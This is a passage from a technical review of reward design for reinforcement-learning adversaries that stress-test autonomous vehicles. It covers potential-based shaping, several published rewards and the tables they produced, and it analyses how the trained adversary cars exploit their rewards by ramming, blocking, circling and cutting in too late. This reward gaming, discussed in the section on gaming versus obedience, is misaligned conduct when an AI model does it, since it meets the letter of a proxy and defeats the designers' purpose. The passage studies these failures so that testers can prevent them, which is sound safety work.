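The rule about endings is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains that each step takes back the potential added by the previous one, but no step follows the last to take back what it added. If the designer in the example forgets to reset the potential at the 40-step limit, the hovering adversary keeps 0.95^40 × 0.5, or 0.06, and the bonus has to exceed about 0.1. The error is small here but grows with shorter runs and weaker discounting.

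A plain reward for closeness has no such cancellation, and its total depends on how long the adversary stays near. Rewarding approach without penalizing retreat fails in a different way. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the original paper, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, and collected the reward on each lap. An adversary with this reward could repeatedly close in on the ego vehicle and drop back.

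Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much it matters whether a reward for approaching a goal also penalizes retreat. Their agent sees only nearby squares and must cross a small grid to a goal through the only opening in a wall or a strip of lava. When it received a bonus for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for increasing it, the agent didn't learn the task in any of 20 runs and went in loops in almost every test. When they used the same distance as a proper potential, which also penalizes retreat, the agent learned the task in 17 of 20 runs.

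But 19 of 20 runs also learned without shaping. The guarantee concerns the best policy, not how quickly an agent finds it. On the lava task, the straight-line potential gave no clear benefit over the unshaped reward, while a potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning. With the straight-line potential, the agent also entered the lava in 53% of early training runs, compared with 23% without shaping. This happened because the potential was the negative distance to the goal, so resetting it to zero at any ending, including a fatal one, gave the agent an immediate reward. An adversary whose potential is the negative gap to the ego vehicle would be rewarded in the same way when it leaves the road. This reward cancels out over the full run, but an adversary has not yet learned that early in training.

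Potential-based shaping has a further limit in adversarial testing. It removes the incentive to hover but preserves whatever else the reward favours, including ramming if every collision earns the same bonus. It is still an easy precaution, and it is odd that so few designs use it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping without the guarantee, as do the two driving adversaries described below.

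### What different objectives find

*AdvSim* gives a rare direct comparison of objectives on the same traffic, and shows how far the results depend on what the search maximises. Wang and colleagues start from recorded scenes, alter the path of one nearby vehicle, and recompute what the ego vehicle's laser scanner would have registered. The tested software then plans the next five seconds, and the search scores that plan. The hovering described above can't arise, because the method has no learned policy and the ego vehicle does not replan during the five seconds.

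The full objective adds three terms. The first is the distance between the software's plan and the path a human driver took in the recording. The second measures collisions, summed over all time steps. The third measures lane violations and uncomfortable driving, such as strong acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Wang and colleagues ran the search with different combinations of these terms against P3, a planner that works directly from sensor data. They also tried an older objective that only minimises the distance to the ego vehicle.

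| What the search maximised | Collisions within 5 s | Distance from human path | Sideways acceleration | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original traffic) | 8.5% | 4.74 m | 3.09 m/s² | 1.79 m/s³ |
| Deviation from human path | 14.8% | 7.06 m | 3.22 m/s² | 2.31 m/s³ |
| Collision | 30.6% | 5.31 m | 3.01 m/s² | 1.86 m/s³ |
| Rules and comfort | 9.0% | 5.30 m | 3.52 m/s² | 2.08 m/s³ |
| Deviation and collision | 32.0% | 6.63 m | 3.18 m/s² | 2.18 m/s³ |
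| Collision, rules and comfort | 30.6% | 5.61 m | 3.44 m/s² | 2.07 m/s³ |
| All three | 29.5% | 6.12 m | 3.33 m/s² | 2.17 m/s³ |
| Closeness to the ego vehicle | 13.5% | 5.57 m | 3.16 m/s² | 2.00 m/s³ |

The search mostly produces the behavior its objective rewards. The rules-and-comfort cost produces the strongest sideways acceleration and almost no additional collisions. Deviation from the human path produces the strangest plans, and also the most jerk, which it does not target. The objective with all three costs does fairly well on every measure but is not the most effective on any. Wang and colleagues used deviation plus collision for most of their experiments because they cared most about crashes, though its lead over the collision cost alone is too small to mean much.

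The last row is the most relevant to anyone who builds a reward from a distance metric. Minimising the distance to the ego vehicle raised the collision rate by 5 percentage points, while the collision cost raised it by 22. Cars in neighbouring lanes routinely pass very close to each other without any danger of touching. If such a pass earns full reward, the search cannot increase its reward by finding a collision instead.

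Wang and colleagues also varied the search algorithm. The collision rate ranged from 14.6% to 28.5% across five algorithms and more widely, from 9.0% to 32.0%, across objectives. The comparison is loose because the algorithms had very different computing budgets, but it agrees with what Humeniuk and colleagues found when they changed the reward and kept the learning method.

### Weights in a published reward

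Papers on adversarial testing often describe the terms of a reward but leave out the numbers. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives all of its numbers, so readers can repeat the hovering calculation on a real design. The adversary drives in the CARLA simulator, where it overtakes the ego vehicle, cuts in and then interferes with it. It chooses a sideways position and a target speed, and a planner turns these into a smooth path, which rules out the most violent swerves without a penalty in the reward.

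The reward has a closeness term, a speed term and a collision bonus of 200. With the published constants, the size of the closeness term for an adversary directly ahead at a gap of x metres works out as

18 × (9.6 − e^(x²/100)) / 8.6

and it is zero beyond about 15 metres. It reaches 18 when the bumpers touch, but it is already 14.4 at 10 metres and 17.4 at 5 metres. The adversary gains very little by closing the last few metres. The speed term charges it for driving fast, about 1.4 per step at 10 metres per second, so that it has a reason to slow down in front of the ego vehicle.

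At a gap of 5 metres and that speed, the adversary therefore earns a reward of 16 per step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the collision bonus equals about 13 steps of this reward, or 1.3 seconds of driving if the adversary is rewarded at every 0.1-second simulation step. If more time than that remains, the adversary earns more by staying close than by crashing.

This calculation follows the stated aim of keeping the adversary as close to the ego vehicle as possible, but the printed formulas define the closeness term as a positive number and then subtract it, which would penalise the adversary by 18 per step at contact. The preprint, *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving* (2024), has the same signs. The trained adversary stays in front of the ego vehicle, blocks it, and repeatedly speeds up and slows down, which suggests that the code rewarded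 closeness. The two cars collide at the highest difficulty, but an adversary that brakes a few metres ahead can cause a collision without seeking the closeness bonus.

Yang and colleagues then use the same reward to grade difficulty. They save copies of the adversary during training and select the five whose average total rewards are closest to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the highest total reached. The 80% copy, for instance, provides examples of difficulty 0.8. Another neural network learns from all five copies and takes the desired difficulty as an input, so a tester can also choose difficulties between these five levels.

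This makes difficulty easy to adjust, but the scale measures the adversary's reward. Since closeness makes up most of that reward, difficulty 0.8 may mean little more than that the adversary spends longer near the ego vehicle. A half-trained adversary may also be clumsy rather than mild. Yang and colleagues again use the average reward per run to check the scale, so the check would not reveal an error in the reward. Measuring how often several different driving systems fail at each setting would give better evidence.

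### A collision term that changes sign

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, put the dial into the reward itself. The tester chooses an angle α between 0° and 90°, and at every step the adversary receives

r = sin(α) × r_adv + cos(α) × r_eff + ω_p × r_penalty + ω_c × r_collision

where r_adv pays for interfering with the ego vehicle, r_eff pays for the adversary's own progress, and r_penalty covers leaving the road. At low angles, the adversary mostly minds its own journey. The collision term is −1 up to 27° and +1 above that, so the same crash is a mistake in an easy test and a success in a hard one. The adversary also receives α as an input, which lets one policy cover the whole range. A test starts at the lowest intensity and moves up until the ego vehicle fails.

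The interference term gives the adversary a reward of 1 per step while the ego vehicle is slower than 0.5 metres per second, or 0.5 while it is slower than 3.5. It also gives 0.8 for being in front of the ego vehicle within 15 metres, and 1 for braking harder than 1.5 metres per second squared within 6 metres. Its distance term discourages the adversary from coming too close. At an unsignalled junction, Guo and colleagues tested three ego vehicles at five intensities. One follows hand-written rules. The other two learned to drive by reinforcement learning, and one of them has a memory of earlier steps.

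| α | Weight of interference | Weight of own progress | Collision term | Collisions: rules | Collisions: learned | Collisions: learned, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0.16 | 0.99 | −1 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 27° | 0.45 | 0.89 | −1 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | +1 | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| 63° | 0.89 | 0.45 | +1 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 81° | 0.99 | 0.16 | +1 | 98% | 96% | 98% |

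A higher dial setting clearly brings more collisions, but it is less clear that the change of sign is responsible. For two of the ego vehicles, collisions first become common when the sign changes, between 27° and 45°. The larger jump comes between 45° and 63°, where the collision term doesn't change. The ego vehicle with memory crashes in about a quarter of runs or more even when the adversary loses a point for each collision. The experiment can't separate the effects of the weights and the sign because they change together, but flipping the sign at a fixed angle would.

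Blocking seems to matter more than the collision term. Guo and colleagues do not give values for the ω weights or the weights inside r_adv. If all of them are 1 and the distance term is left out, an adversary at 81° that stands in front of a stopped ego vehicle earns 0.99 × 1.8 for interference and loses 0.16 × 0.5 for not moving. The total is 1.7 at every step, while a collision adds 1 only once. If a collision ends the run, the adversary does better by keeping the ego vehicle waiting. Guo and colleagues write that causing collisions is not the adversary's goal, and they describe it at the two highest settings as lingering or stopping in the ego vehicle's lane until the ego vehicle runs into it.

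The same angle also has different effects on different roads. Against the rule-based ego vehicle, the highest setting led to collisions in 98% of runs at the junction and 80% on a highway, but only 16% where two roads merge. On the highway, the collision rate even fell from 20% to 12% between 45° and 63°. A tester can use the angle to make one scenario harder, but surviving 81° at a merge is not equivalent to surviving it at a junction.

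## How adversaries have exploited their rewards

Trained adversaries have rammed the ego vehicle, cut in too close for it to react, and blocked its way. In most of these cases, a particular term in the reward function favoured the behaviour, and readers can often identify it from the published formula. The evidence is uneven because some researchers observed these behaviours, while others only warn of them or add a rule in advance to prevent them.

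### Ramming

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, trained three cars to disrupt a lane change. The ego vehicle tries to move into the left lane within 30 seconds and 300 metres. The three adversaries stay in their lanes and can only speed up or slow down. They share one reward, which is the ego vehicle's own reward with the sign reversed, plus a penalty for breaking traffic rules:

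r = −r_ego + β × r_rule

The ego vehicle's reward is 100 for completing the lane change, −50 for a collision, and a tenth of its speed at every other step. The rule term is −50 when an adversary breaks the law, and β sets its weight. If the penalty applies once per crash, the possible outcomes are worth this much to the adversaries:

| Outcome | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle completes the lane change | −100 | −100 |
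| Adversary rams the ego vehicle illegally | 45 | 0 |
| Collision without a broken rule | 50 | 50 |
| Ego vehicle keeps driving at 10 m/s | −1 per step | −1 per step |
| Ego vehicle stands still | 0 per step | 0 per step |

With β at 0.1, the rear car in the left lane learned to accelerate suddenly into the ego vehicle, even though it would be to blame for the accident. The table shows that ramming earns only 5 points less at this setting than a collision in which every adversary obeys the law, so the penalty was too small to prevent it. The crash rate was high at this setting and fell as β rose. Ramming no longer yields a net reward at a β of 1, the value Chen and colleagues used in their main experiments. They also warn that adversaries with no rule term may rush at the ego vehicle, but they report no experiment on this.

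A reward for closeness can also lead to ramming. *ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) examines KING, an earlier method that adjusts the paths of surrounding cars by gradient-based optimisation. KING minimises the average distance between the ego vehicle and the car closest to it on average. If that car is behind the ego vehicle, the gradient makes it speed up and align with the ego vehicle's heading, which usually ends in a rear-end collision. *ReGentS* reports that many of KING's collisions were of this kind but gives no count. The ego vehicle can hardly avoid these collisions in dense traffic.

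Their own method excludes any car that spends most of the original recording in a 45-degree sector behind the ego vehicle. It caused collisions in 60% of the scenes that had none before, compared with 49% for KING. These rates count every collision, so they don't show how many were useful. (Simulated pedestrians have produced a similar kind of worthless crash by walking into cars that had already stopped.)

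### Side effects of an average distance

KING's cost can also favour staying near the ego vehicle over hitting it. Suppose a car drives 10 metres from the ego vehicle for five seconds, then turns off and is 50 metres away on average for the next five. Its average distance over the run is 30 metres. If it moved in to hit the ego vehicle before turning off, and so halved its average distance over the first five seconds, the overall average would fall only to 27.5 metres. If it skipped the turn and stayed 10 metres away, the average would fall to 10 metres. Yin and colleagues show a similar case, in which a car is about to turn right and the optimisation pulls it back towards the ego vehicle.

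They also found that the search could keep targeting a stopped car. KING adjusts only the car with the lowest average distance to the ego vehicle, and each adjustment brings that car closer still, so KING tends to keep adjusting the car it chose in the first round. In their example, another car turning at the junction could have caused a more interesting collision that the ego vehicle could have avoided.

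Other adversaries swerved left and right ahead of the ego vehicle, and one hit a third car, although slowing down would have been enough to cause a collision with the ego vehicle. The swerving is a fault in the search, not an exploit, because the cost function does not reward the swerve itself. When a car ahead points slightly away from the ego vehicle's heading, the gradient turns it further the same way, and the next correction is larger. A better optimiser would probably have found the simpler solution.

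### Blocking the road

At a β of 1, Chen and colleagues' adversaries mostly blocked one of the two controllers tested, which follows hand-written rules and changes lanes only when the gap is large enough. The two cars in front held it back while the car behind closed the gap. The controller's success rate fell from over 99% in normal traffic to 7.1%, but it avoided a crash in most runs. The reward encourages blocking because the adversaries lose 100 points when the ego vehicle completes a lane change and none when it is stationary. But a controller should refuse an unsafe gap, so the 7.1% success rate is a poor measure of its faults.

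The other controller had learned to change lanes by reinforcement learning. Under the same reward it crashed in 90.6% of runs, sometimes because it drove too aggressively and hit one of the cars ahead. So a reward that produces useful failures with one controller can produce mostly worthless ones with another.

Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, report a stranger form of blocking. They trained an adversary in the CARLA simulator to hit the ego vehicle as hard as possible, so that the ego vehicle would learn to drive defensively. The adversary starts some distance ahead, facing the ego vehicle. Its reward has six terms:

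- It earns points for speed, for closeness to the ego vehicle, and for hitting it. Hitting anything else brings a penalty.
- It loses points for straying from a planned route towards the ego vehicle's starting point.
- It earns points for getting closer to that starting point.
- It loses points for sharp steering.

Without the last three terms, the adversary learned to circle in the road at top speed and block the ego vehicle's route. Gupta and colleagues expected this to produce many collisions but less varied data, so they kept the terms. They report no separate figures for the circling version. The final adversary hit the ego vehicle in 22% to 34% of 100 trials, depending on how they had trained the ego vehicle.

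The reward for circling probably came from closeness and from the eventual collision. The printed speed term is proportional to v(cos θ − sin θ), where v is the adversary's speed and θ is the angle between its direction of travel and the lane, so it averages to zero over a full circle at constant speed. Speed could have contributed if the circling version used a speed term that ignored direction, like one that Gupta and colleagues tried and rejected for the ego vehicle. The three missing terms would all have discouraged circling, because a circling car steers constantly, leaves its route and gets no closer to its destination.

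Guo and colleagues' adversary earned its reward in much the same way, by lingering in the ego vehicle's lane at high intensity. In both cases the adversary didn't need to chase the ego vehicle, since the ego vehicle had to come to it.

### Limits set in advance

Some designers restrict what the adversary can do. In *ARC* (2021) and *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), the adversary is a lead car that controls only its acceleration, so it cannot ram the ego vehicle from the side or from behind. Its reward grows as the ego vehicle's headway shrinks, and is capped at 100 because it would otherwise tend to infinity at contact. Both papers also limit the lead car's speed and acceleration. In *ARC*, it drives at 12 to 30 metres per second and brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared, so that the ego vehicle can prevent every collision.

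These limits seem reasonable. Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second with a headway of 2 seconds, which the tested controllers in the 2020 paper aim to keep. The gap is 60 metres, and the lead car needs another 75 metres to stop, so the ego vehicle has 135 metres in which to stop. If it reacts after half a second and brakes equally hard, it stops within 90 metres. On the most slippery road in *ARC*, where it can brake at only about 3.9 metres per second squared, it needs 130 metres, which is still just enough. But the limits were chosen as a precaution, so they are not evidence that an adversary would have misbehaved without them.

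### An adversary that also has to drive well

Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella tried to discourage worthless crashes through the reward in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their adversary drives ahead of the ego vehicle on a two-lane highway in HighwayEnv. It starts as a copy of the ego vehicle's neural network, so it can already drive, and then learns from the sum of two rewards.

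One reward is for good driving, which here means high speed and keeping to the right lane. It is the ego vehicle's own reward without the penalty for collisions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 per step. The other is for attack, and takes one of three values at each step:

- If the adversary is faster than the ego vehicle and so pulls away, it loses the difference in speed plus 0.01.
- If the cars have different sideways speeds, it loses a third of the difference. This discourages lane changes only mildly, since the adversary may need one to get in front of the ego vehicle.
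- Otherwise it earns 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the cars.

A collision adds a bonus of a tenth of the driving reward collected during the run. If the attack reward has been positive at every step, the bonus also includes a tenth of the attack reward. The run ends without a failure after 30 steps or as soon as the ego vehicle overtakes the adversary. Ending the run on overtaking prevents the adversary from ramming the ego vehicle from behind, again as a precaution rather than a response to observed ramming.

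The adversary caused a collision in 95% of test runs on average, compared with 39% for a car that chose its actions at random. The ego vehicle had crashed in about 1% of runs when driving behind a car that followed ordinary driving rules. Doreste and colleagues show two collision patterns. In one, both cars change lanes at the same moment and the ego vehicle hits the adversary. In the other, the adversary moves into the ego vehicle's lane and the ego vehicle fails to slow down in time.

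It is unclear why this reward leads to crashes, since the adversary could earn more total points without crashing. A run that ended in a collision lasted about three steps and could earn at most 6.6 points, counting up to 2 per step plus the bonus. An adversary that stayed ahead at top speed in the right lane, with an equally fast ego vehicle behind it, would earn almost 1 point per step for 30 steps. Crashing is the better plan only if the discount factor is below about 0.8. Doreste and colleagues took their learning settings from a software library and do not report the discount factor. If it was low, the adversary crashed because it gave little weight to later rewards, and the good-driving term restrained it less than the formula suggests.

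Doreste and colleagues retrained the ego vehicle against the finished adversary, and the ego vehicle's failure rate fell to zero. Some driving policy could therefore prevent these collisions, at least against an adversary that had stopped learning. But the ego vehicle achieved this by dropping to its minimum speed of 20 metres per second, which is a drawback because few drivers will ever meet such an adversary. Doreste and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a lower collision penalty for the ego vehicle where such attacks are very unlikely.

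The starting positions are also in doubt, because the stated distance of 0.5 to 2 metres from the ego vehicle to the adversary ahead probably isn't the gap between the bumpers. Both cars start at random speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second. If they shared a lane and the gap closed at 10 metres per second, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 25 metres per second squared or more to avoid a crash, which no ordinary car can do. A failure rate of zero would then be impossible.

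This adversary did worse than genetic search under Humeniuk and colleagues' safe-distance rule. Speed and lane choice don't measure distance, so an adversary can score well for good driving and still cut in too close.

### Cutting in too close

*AuthSim* gives the best direct evidence on the metrics, because Yang and colleagues changed only the reward. They trained four adversaries, each on a different reward: time to collision (TTC), time to brake (TTB), the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), and a reward of their own. Each adversary trained for 20,000 runs on a three-lane highway in HighwayEnv. At intervals, the program gave the adversary control of a car within 75 metres of the ego vehicle, preferably a slower one ahead, while the other cars imitated recorded human driving. Yang and colleagues then generated 1,000 scenarios with each adversary.

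Their own reward divides the road ahead of the ego vehicle into three regions. Let v be the closing speed and assume that the adversary keeps its present speed. After simplification, the printed formulas for the outer edges of the regions become

danger = v² / (2b)

boundary = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b)

safety = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b_min)

The first is the distance the ego vehicle needs if it brakes immediately at its maximum of b = 4 metres per second squared. The second allows a response time ρ of 0.3 seconds, during which the vehicle may still accelerate at a = 2. The third allows the same response time but assumes very gentle braking, at b_min = 0.2.

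| Closing speed | Danger region | Boundary region | Safety region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | none | 0 to 0.1 m | 0.1 to 1 m |
| 5 m/s | 0 to 3.1 m | 3.1 to 5.5 m | 5.5 to 80 m |
| 10 m/s | 0 to 12.5 m | 12.5 to 17.1 m | 17.1 to 284 m |

At each step, the adversary earns the area of its car that lies in each region, multiplied by that region's weight. Yang and colleagues call the weights probabilities and do not give their values. They assign a low weight to the danger region, where real drivers seldom go, and shift weight from the safety region, where the adversary would pose little threat, to the boundary region.

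As a useful side effect of this design, the adversary can't earn much by staying in the boundary region when both cars drive at the same speed, because the region is then only 14 centimetres deep. To earn more, it needs the ego vehicle to be closing in. But by definition, the ego vehicle can always avoid a collision in this region only if it brakes instantly. With a normal reaction, which can take the full 0.3 seconds, it may fail to.

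Yang and colleagues call a collision valid if the ego vehicle struck the other car, and invalid if the other car struck the ego vehicle. The last column of the table is calculated from their settings.

| Reward | Collisions | Valid | Valid cut-ins | Average cut-in distance | Average time from cut-in to impact | Speed the ego vehicle can shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 290 | 222 | 180 | 4.63 m | 0.49 s | 0.8 m/s |
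| TTB | 256 | 162 | 121 | 5.57 m | 0.63 s | 1.3 m/s |
| DRAC | 290 | 205 | 162 | 6.86 m | 0.59 s | 1.2 m/s |
| Regions | 287 | 270 | 232 | 7.22 m | 0.75 s | 1.8 m/s |

The region reward clearly reduced ramming. The adversary itself struck the ego vehicle 49 times when trained on TTC, 72 times on TTB and 69 times on DRAC, but only 8 times on the regions. The likely reason is simple: TTC and DRAC measure danger between any two cars in line, so they also reward an adversary that approaches from behind, while the regions lie ahead of the ego vehicle. (The TTB result is harder to interpret because of the doubtful sign in the printed formula.)

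The three older metrics are not the only cause of invalid collisions. Yang and colleagues also tested NADE, a method that makes dangerous moves more likely in otherwise natural traffic and does not use any of these rewards. Another car struck the ego vehicle in 76 of NADE's 192 collisions (40%), a higher share than for any of the trained adversaries.

### What a valid collision proves

Whether a collision is labelled "valid" depends on which car hit the other, and an adversary can make the ego vehicle hit it by cutting in just ahead. With the TTC reward, the average collision came 0.49 seconds after the adversary touched the lane marking. A response time of 0.3 seconds leaves the ego vehicle 0.19 seconds to brake, which slows it by 0.76 metres per second at a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. With the region reward, it has 0.45 seconds to brake and slows by 1.8 metres per second.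 If it accelerates during the response time, as the boundary formula allows, it first gains 0.6 metres per second in both cases.

Whether so little braking can prevent a collision depends on the closing speed. Braking is enough only if the time to brake at the cut-in is longer than the response time. With t as the time from cut-in to impact if nobody brakes, this means

v < 2b(t − ρ)

which is 1.5 metres per second for the average TTC cut-in and 3.6 for the average cut-in with the region reward. If the distances in the table are gaps between bumpers, the actual closing speeds were about 4.63/0.49 = 9.4 and 7.22/0.75 = 9.6 metres per second, and braking could not have prevented either collision. Steering would hardly have helped. To move even 1 metre sideways in 0.45 seconds, a car must accelerate sideways at about 10 metres per second squared, roughly the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry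 road.

Yang and colleagues do not say how they measured the distance. If they measured between the centres of cars 5 metres long, the average region-reward cut-in had a gap of 2.2 metres and a closing speed of about 3 metres per second, and the ego vehicle could only just have avoided the collision. The average TTC cut-in would have begun with the two cars partly side by side, which makes it a sideswipe and hardly the ego vehicle's fault. The averages also cover only cut-ins that ended in a collision, and some of those left more time than the average.

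On either reading, the region reward gave the ego vehicle more time than the TTC reward did. But the 270 valid collisions can't all be assumed to be faults. Without cut-ins, the region reward produced 38 valid collisions, compared with 42 for TTC, 41 for TTB and 43 for DRAC. Its whole lead therefore comes from cut-ins, where the "valid" label is least reliable.

The paper's counts also differ slightly between tables. Its table of cut-ins lists 212 valid collisions for TTC, 155 for TTB and 200 for DRAC, which is 10, 7 and 5 fewer than its table of collision types. The lower totals leave 32, 34 and 38 collisions without cut-ins, and the region reward still has no lead.

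A stricter rule for which collisions count can change the results a great deal. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counted only collisions that a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided. Its generator reached 88.7%, about twice the share of the best outside method in the comparison.

### Gaming or obedience

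One can argue that these adversaries exploited nothing. Chen and colleagues' formula gives an illegal crash 45 points when β is 0.1, so anyone who does the arithmetic can predict the ramming. Yang and colleagues similarly attribute the extreme collisions in earlier methods to objectives that encourage any form of attack. On this view, the adversary correctly optimized a poorly designed reward, and calling that gaming shifts attention away from the person who designed it.

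Humeniuk and colleagues, by contrast, call it reward hacking when an adversary causes collisions through unrealistic and overly aggressive manoeuvres. Their usage fits the definition of gaming given earlier. In all of these papers, the tester's purpose is clear and the reward is a proxy for it. In ordinary traffic, a low TTC is often a sign that a driver should have reacted sooner. When an adversary produces a low TTC by cutting in half a second before impact, the value is no longer a sign of that, as Goodhart's law would predict. The circling adversary also fits this reading, since each term in its reward looks sensible and none refers to circling.

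An adversary seems to be obeying its reward, rather than gaming it, when the reward is the same for every collision, because such a reward never distinguished useful collisions from worthless ones. It is gaming a metric when the metric works in normal traffic but fails once an adversary optimises it. The difference matters when a designer makes a correction, because a poor instruction needs rewriting only once, while a new metric is another proxy for safety that the next adversary may exploit. At a β of 1, ramming was no longer worthwhile, and Chen and colleagues' adversaries kept the rule-based controller in its lane instead. The region reward nearly eliminated ramming, and its adversary made more late cut-ins than any of the others.

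## Likelihood: rewarding the most probable collision

Most of the rewards described so far do not depend on how likely the adversary's behaviour is. A car that cuts in half a second before impact gets the same reward whether this manoeuvre is common or rare. Adaptive stress testing (AST) penalises the adversary for improbable behaviour, so that it searches for the most probable failure.

### From aircraft to pedestrian crossings

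The method comes from aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An unrestricted adversary can nearly always cause a failure, for instance by making an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment, so they looked for the most likely failure.

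When the pilots are not following an instruction, the simulator draws their commands from a statistical model of real flights, based on radar data. The adversary influences these commands by picking the random seed for each draw. Its reward at every step is the logarithm of the probability of what happened. At the end, it receives a fixed bonus if there was a near collision. Otherwise, it loses points in proportion to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

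The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 starting situations. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to respond to the first instruction, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In the other 82, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The car's software is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the car ahead at a safe distance. Koren and colleagues modified it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car ahead. The adversary sets each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. Its reward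 has three cases:

- When a collision occurs, it receives 0.
- When the run ends without a collision, it receives −10,000 − 1,000D, where D is the final distance in metres between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
- At every other step, it receives −log(1 + M), where M measures how unusual its action is.

M is the Mahalanobis distance. In this model, the expected value of every acceleration and measurement error is zero and they vary independently, so

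M = √( Σ (a_i / σ_i)² )

where a_i is one component of the action and σ_i is its standard deviation. A pedestrian who holds course in front of accurate sensors costs the adversary nothing. With the published variance of 0.01, a sideways acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared is five standard deviations from the mean and costs log 6, or 1.8 points.

### Why the likeliest failure wins

Suppose that the reward per step is the logarithm of the action's probability, as in the aircraft tests. The model treats the steps as independent, so the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities:

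log p(a_0) + log p(a_1) + … = log [ p(a_0) × p(a_1) × … ]

Every failure brings the same final reward, so the failure with the highest total is the most probable one. The large penalty for runs without a failure ranks them below all failures. In the crossing study, a run lasts up to 100 steps, so the per-step penalties would add up to 10,000 points only if M were typically about e^100, which is far too large to occur in practice. Probability therefore only affects the ranking among crashes, and an AST search can return a very improbable collision if it finds no more probable one.

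The charge in the crossing study is only a stand-in for the log-probability. Under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume, the log-probability falls by M²/2, which grows much faster than log(1 + M). This can reverse the order of two failures:

| Disturbances needed for the crash | Change in log-probability | Total with −log(1 + M) | Total with −M |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with M = 4 | −8 | −1.6 | −4 |
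| Four with M = 1 each | −2 | −2.8 | −4 |

The four mild disturbances are about 400 times as probable as the single strong one, yet the crossing reward favours the strong one. Later studies use M itself as the penalty, which makes the two equal. A penalty of M²/2 would rank them correctly. Discounting adds a smaller distortion. Lee and colleagues do not discount, because the discounted sum would no longer match the log-probability. Koren and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so an improbable action at step 50 is penalised about 40% less than the same action at the start.

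They compared two search methods. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences and spends more time on promising branches. The other method uses a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In the table, distances are from the middle of the car's lane.

| Pedestrians | Total, tree search | Total, neural network | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m away | −131 | −62 | Pedestrian |
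| One, starting 4 m away | −38 | −1.7 | Car |
| Two, starting 2 m and 5 m away on opposite sides | −161 | −52 | Pedestrian |

The neural network found a more likely failure than the tree search did in all three scenarios, and in two of them it used less than 1% as many simulator steps. Much of the difference in likelihood comes from small sensor errors that the tree search could not reduce to zero.

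AST is most useful in the second scenario, where the pedestrian walks almost straight ahead and the car hits them because its software ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road. Engineers can fix this by making the software track people on the kerb as well. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian has to turn towards the car to cause a crash, and the engineers learn nothing about how to improve the car. The totals reflect this difference, since a total near zero means that the crash required almost nothing unusual from the pedestrian. When that happens, engineers should check the car's software first.

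Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give another reason to look for the most likely failure, which is that its probability is an upper limit on the probability of each other failure. It is not a limit on their combined probability. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 others at one in a billion each are together ten times as probable.

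### Pedestrians and a stopped car

Corso and colleagues showed that a probable failure can reveal little. In one experiment, two cars approach a crossing one behind the other, at 11.1 and 12.5 metres per second, while a pedestrian steps out from each side. A failure occurs when the lead car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. The search returns the 25 failures with the highest total reward.

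With the usual AST reward, all 25 failures were of the same kind. The lead car stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car, which could not have prevented this. The failures were alike because they were ranked by likelihood, and a slight variation on the most likely failure is nearly as likely, so it ranks next.

Corso and colleagues then replaced the zero for a failure with a bonus for being unlike earlier failures. To compare two runs, they divide each path into n segments, take the centre of each segment, and average the distances between corresponding centres:

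difference = (1/n) Σ ‖c_i − c′_i‖

The bonus is proportional to the average difference from the best failures found so far. With the same number of search iterations, the results were more varied:

| Type of failure | Usual reward | Reward for dissimilar paths |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car brakes too little and comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
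| The second car follows the lead car too closely | 0 | 6 |

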